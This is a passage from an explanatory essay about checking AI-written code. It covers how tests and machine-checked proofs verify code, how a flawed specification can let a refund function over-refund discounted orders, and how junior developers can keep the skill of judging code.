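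In the first version of the study's second experiment, the functions' descriptions happened to state the rules. Zietsman removed the rules because a reviewer could find the faults just by comparing the code with the description. Writing such rules down is therefore an easy way to help AI reviewers, as it was for coding agents.

### What tests and proofs leave to people

A scenario for the insurance function might state that a customer who cancels after 183 days of a leap year owes $600. The faulty code fails this scenario every time, regardless of what the reviewer knows. The scenario will also catch the fault if an agent reintroduces it next year while tidying the code, but it checks only the case it describes.

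A machine-checked proof can cover every case. Someone states a property in a formal language, and a person or a model writes a proof that the code has that property. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof. This comes close to a compiler's guarantee, and Trail of Bits lists such tools among the ones developers would need before they could stop reading code.

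An automated check can guarantee only the property that someone stated. Compilers have the same limit. Code that checks a secret should take the same time for every input, because otherwise an attacker can work out the secret from the delays. Most programming languages give programmers no way to specify this, so a compiler can preserve every result and still make the code insecure.

Suppose the online shop's specification says that a customer who returns an item gets its price back. An agent writes this:

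```
def refund(item):
    return item.list_price
```

A test checks that returning a $40 pair of headphones gives a $40 refund, and it passes. A proof could establish that the refund equals the listed price for every item in the shop. But if a customer buys the headphones and a $60 keyboard, and gets $10 off for spending $100, she pays $90. If she returns both, the shop refunds her $100, which is $10 more than she paid.

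The code does exactly what the specification requires, so the specification is wrong. A better one would require that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid, and the function above would fail it. But this rule doesn't determine how much to refund for the headphones alone. The shop could spread the discount over both items and refund $36, or withdraw the discount because the remaining order is under $100 and refund $30. Both refunds follow the rule, and no proof can establish which one the shop wants.

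Zietsman calls such mistakes specification defects and thinks people have to find them through user testing and by watching how customers use the software. A person can do that without reading code, but someone who has never traced the cause of a wrong refund may not think to ask about discounts.

Stating requirements is also a skill that beginners often lack. In *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, Alenezi (2026) describes a study of failed requests that students had made to a coding model. The results depended on whether a request gave enough information, such as the inputs, the expected outputs and the unusual cases. Replacing the students' informal wording with technical terms mostly didn't help. Even if automated checks make reading code unnecessary, juniors will still need to learn to specify it.

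### Keeping people able to judge code

The empirical evidence on how to preserve skill is mixed. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, students understood their programs better with a chatbot that gave only code snippets than with an agent, but an AI tutor that withheld solutions did not improve learning. Letting students question Gemini about code they were reading made no difference either.

The support for requiring developers to explain their changes is mostly opinion. Some senior engineers and open-source mentors do this and find that it exposes gaps in understanding, but they have not measured whether it closes them. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated moving more of the review burden to an earlier stage among the most useful strategies, but this is also opinion. A company could test the idea by requiring explanations for a random half of its juniors' pull requests and later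 asking the juniors to find faults in similar code.

Practice without AI has the most direct support. In two single-session experiments, people learned or remembered more when they worked without it. But the studies of whole courses found no clear average benefit, and none of these experiments gave working developers regular practice without AI.

Alenezi recommends redesigning courses so that students practise delegating work to AI and verifying the result. The paper synthesises other research and does not test such courses. It cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported over-reliance that led to superficial learning. It also cites evidence that struggling novices who use AI often overestimate how well they did, so companies can't count on juniors to notice that they need practice.

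Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build tests for AI reviewers from bugs in their own repositories. Companies could also ask juniors to find the same bugs without AI. If they repeated this with new bugs every few months, they could see whether the juniors were improving.
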